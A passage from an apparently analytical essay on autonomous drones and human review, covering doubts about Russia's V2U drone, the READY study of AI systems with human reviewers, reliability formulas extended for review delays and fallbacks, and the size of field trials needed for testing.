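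The evidence about Russia is not clear enough to support the argument. CSIS states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest. Just Security says the V2U can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. None of these accounts shows how often it hits the right target. Drones that attack whatever they find may be easy to build, but they could waste most of their warheads on decoys and wrecks.

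CSIS's recommendation is also milder than the warning suggests. CSIS wants the US military to experiment with autonomy in training and exercises, in environments the United States controls. Someone could support that and still want a doubtful strike to wait. A rule for offensive strikes also doesn't have to apply to a ship's defenses. The main disagreement is probably about the drone that loses its link near an important target, because if it holds fire, the attacker may not find the target again. The four conditions above allow some of these attacks, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks an enemy without such limits will win.

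### Testing the whole arrangement

To show which fallback is best, a test must measure more than the anomaly detector. A useful civilian model is READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), which evaluates an AI system together with its human reviewers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied it to 16 AI systems that audited 750 hospital cases. One question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system rated its own confidence, and answers rated below a threshold went to a human.

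The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = ca + (1 − c)h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the reviewers' success rate. The researchers chose each threshold using half of the cases, then froze it and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on R was at least 76%. The table shows four of the results.

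| AI system | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90% | 90% | Only by reviewing everything |

The first two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either but still failed because it sent so few cases to review and its result was too close to the target.

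The study's weak point is h, the reviewers' success rate, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% and did not measure. That assumption also means that no arrangement in the study could exceed 90%. They partly make up for the missing measurement by calculating the lowest h at which each system would still qualify, about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. A military tester could compare such figures with the results of real reviewers on cases with known answers.

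The formula also treats every referred case as reviewed. A military version needs two more quantities, the share of referrals that reviewers decide in time, t, and the share of the remaining cases in which the fallback turns out to be right, f:

R = ca + (1 − c)[th + (1 − t)f]

Suppose the system accepts 80% of cases and is right on 95% of them, and the rest go to reviewers, who are right on 90% of the cases they decide. If reviewers always decide in time, overall reliability is 94%. If they decide only half of their cases in time and the fallback is right on 40% of the others, reliability drops to 89%, even though the software and the reviewers are as accurate as before.

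Delays can change which detector setting is best. The next table compares the original setting in the running example with the stricter one from the discussion of base rates, assuming one reviewer and a deadline of 10 minutes. As before, reviews take 4 minutes on average, and reviewers recognize 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly confirm 5% of normal ones as manipulated.

| Daily outcome | 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 73% detection, 0.1% false alarms |
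|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, no alarm | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Manipulated, reviewer recognizes it in time | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Manipulated, reviewer misses it | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Manipulated, left to the fallback | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Normal, reviewer wrongly confirms it | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Normal, left to the fallback | 70 | 1 |

The stricter setting catches fewer manipulated inputs, but reviewers recognize slightly more of them in time because the queue is shorter. The original setting could still be better if the fallback is to keep watching and drones are plentiful, since it lets only 0.5 manipulated inputs a day through without an alarm. If the fallback is to give up on the target, the system would abandon about 70 normal detections a day under the original setting.

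READY distinguishes between reviews that leave the rest of the task unchanged and interventions that affect what happens next. Testers can replay saved results for the first kind but have to run or simulate the second. Most military referrals are of the second kind, so stored images are not enough to test them. A launcher may leave while its case is waiting, and the drone's fallback determines what the reviewer will see. A realistic trial would include moving targets, jammed links, tired night-shift reviewers and sudden bursts of alarms, with testers who try to exploit the fallback. For each case they would record the flag, the delay, the reviewer's decision, the fallback action and any resulting harm.

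Serious errors are rare, so such trials have to be large. A tester needs about 300 independent cases with no wrongful strikes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of doubtful cases end in one, and 300 frames of the same truck count as one case. Chatrath and colleagues also require a new evaluation when the AI system or the kinds of cases it handles change materially. In a war, that could mean retesting whenever the enemy adopts a new camouflage pattern, and a full trial would often take longer than the pattern stays in use. Testers may have to run a short check on the new pattern first and set a more cautious fallback until the full trial is complete.
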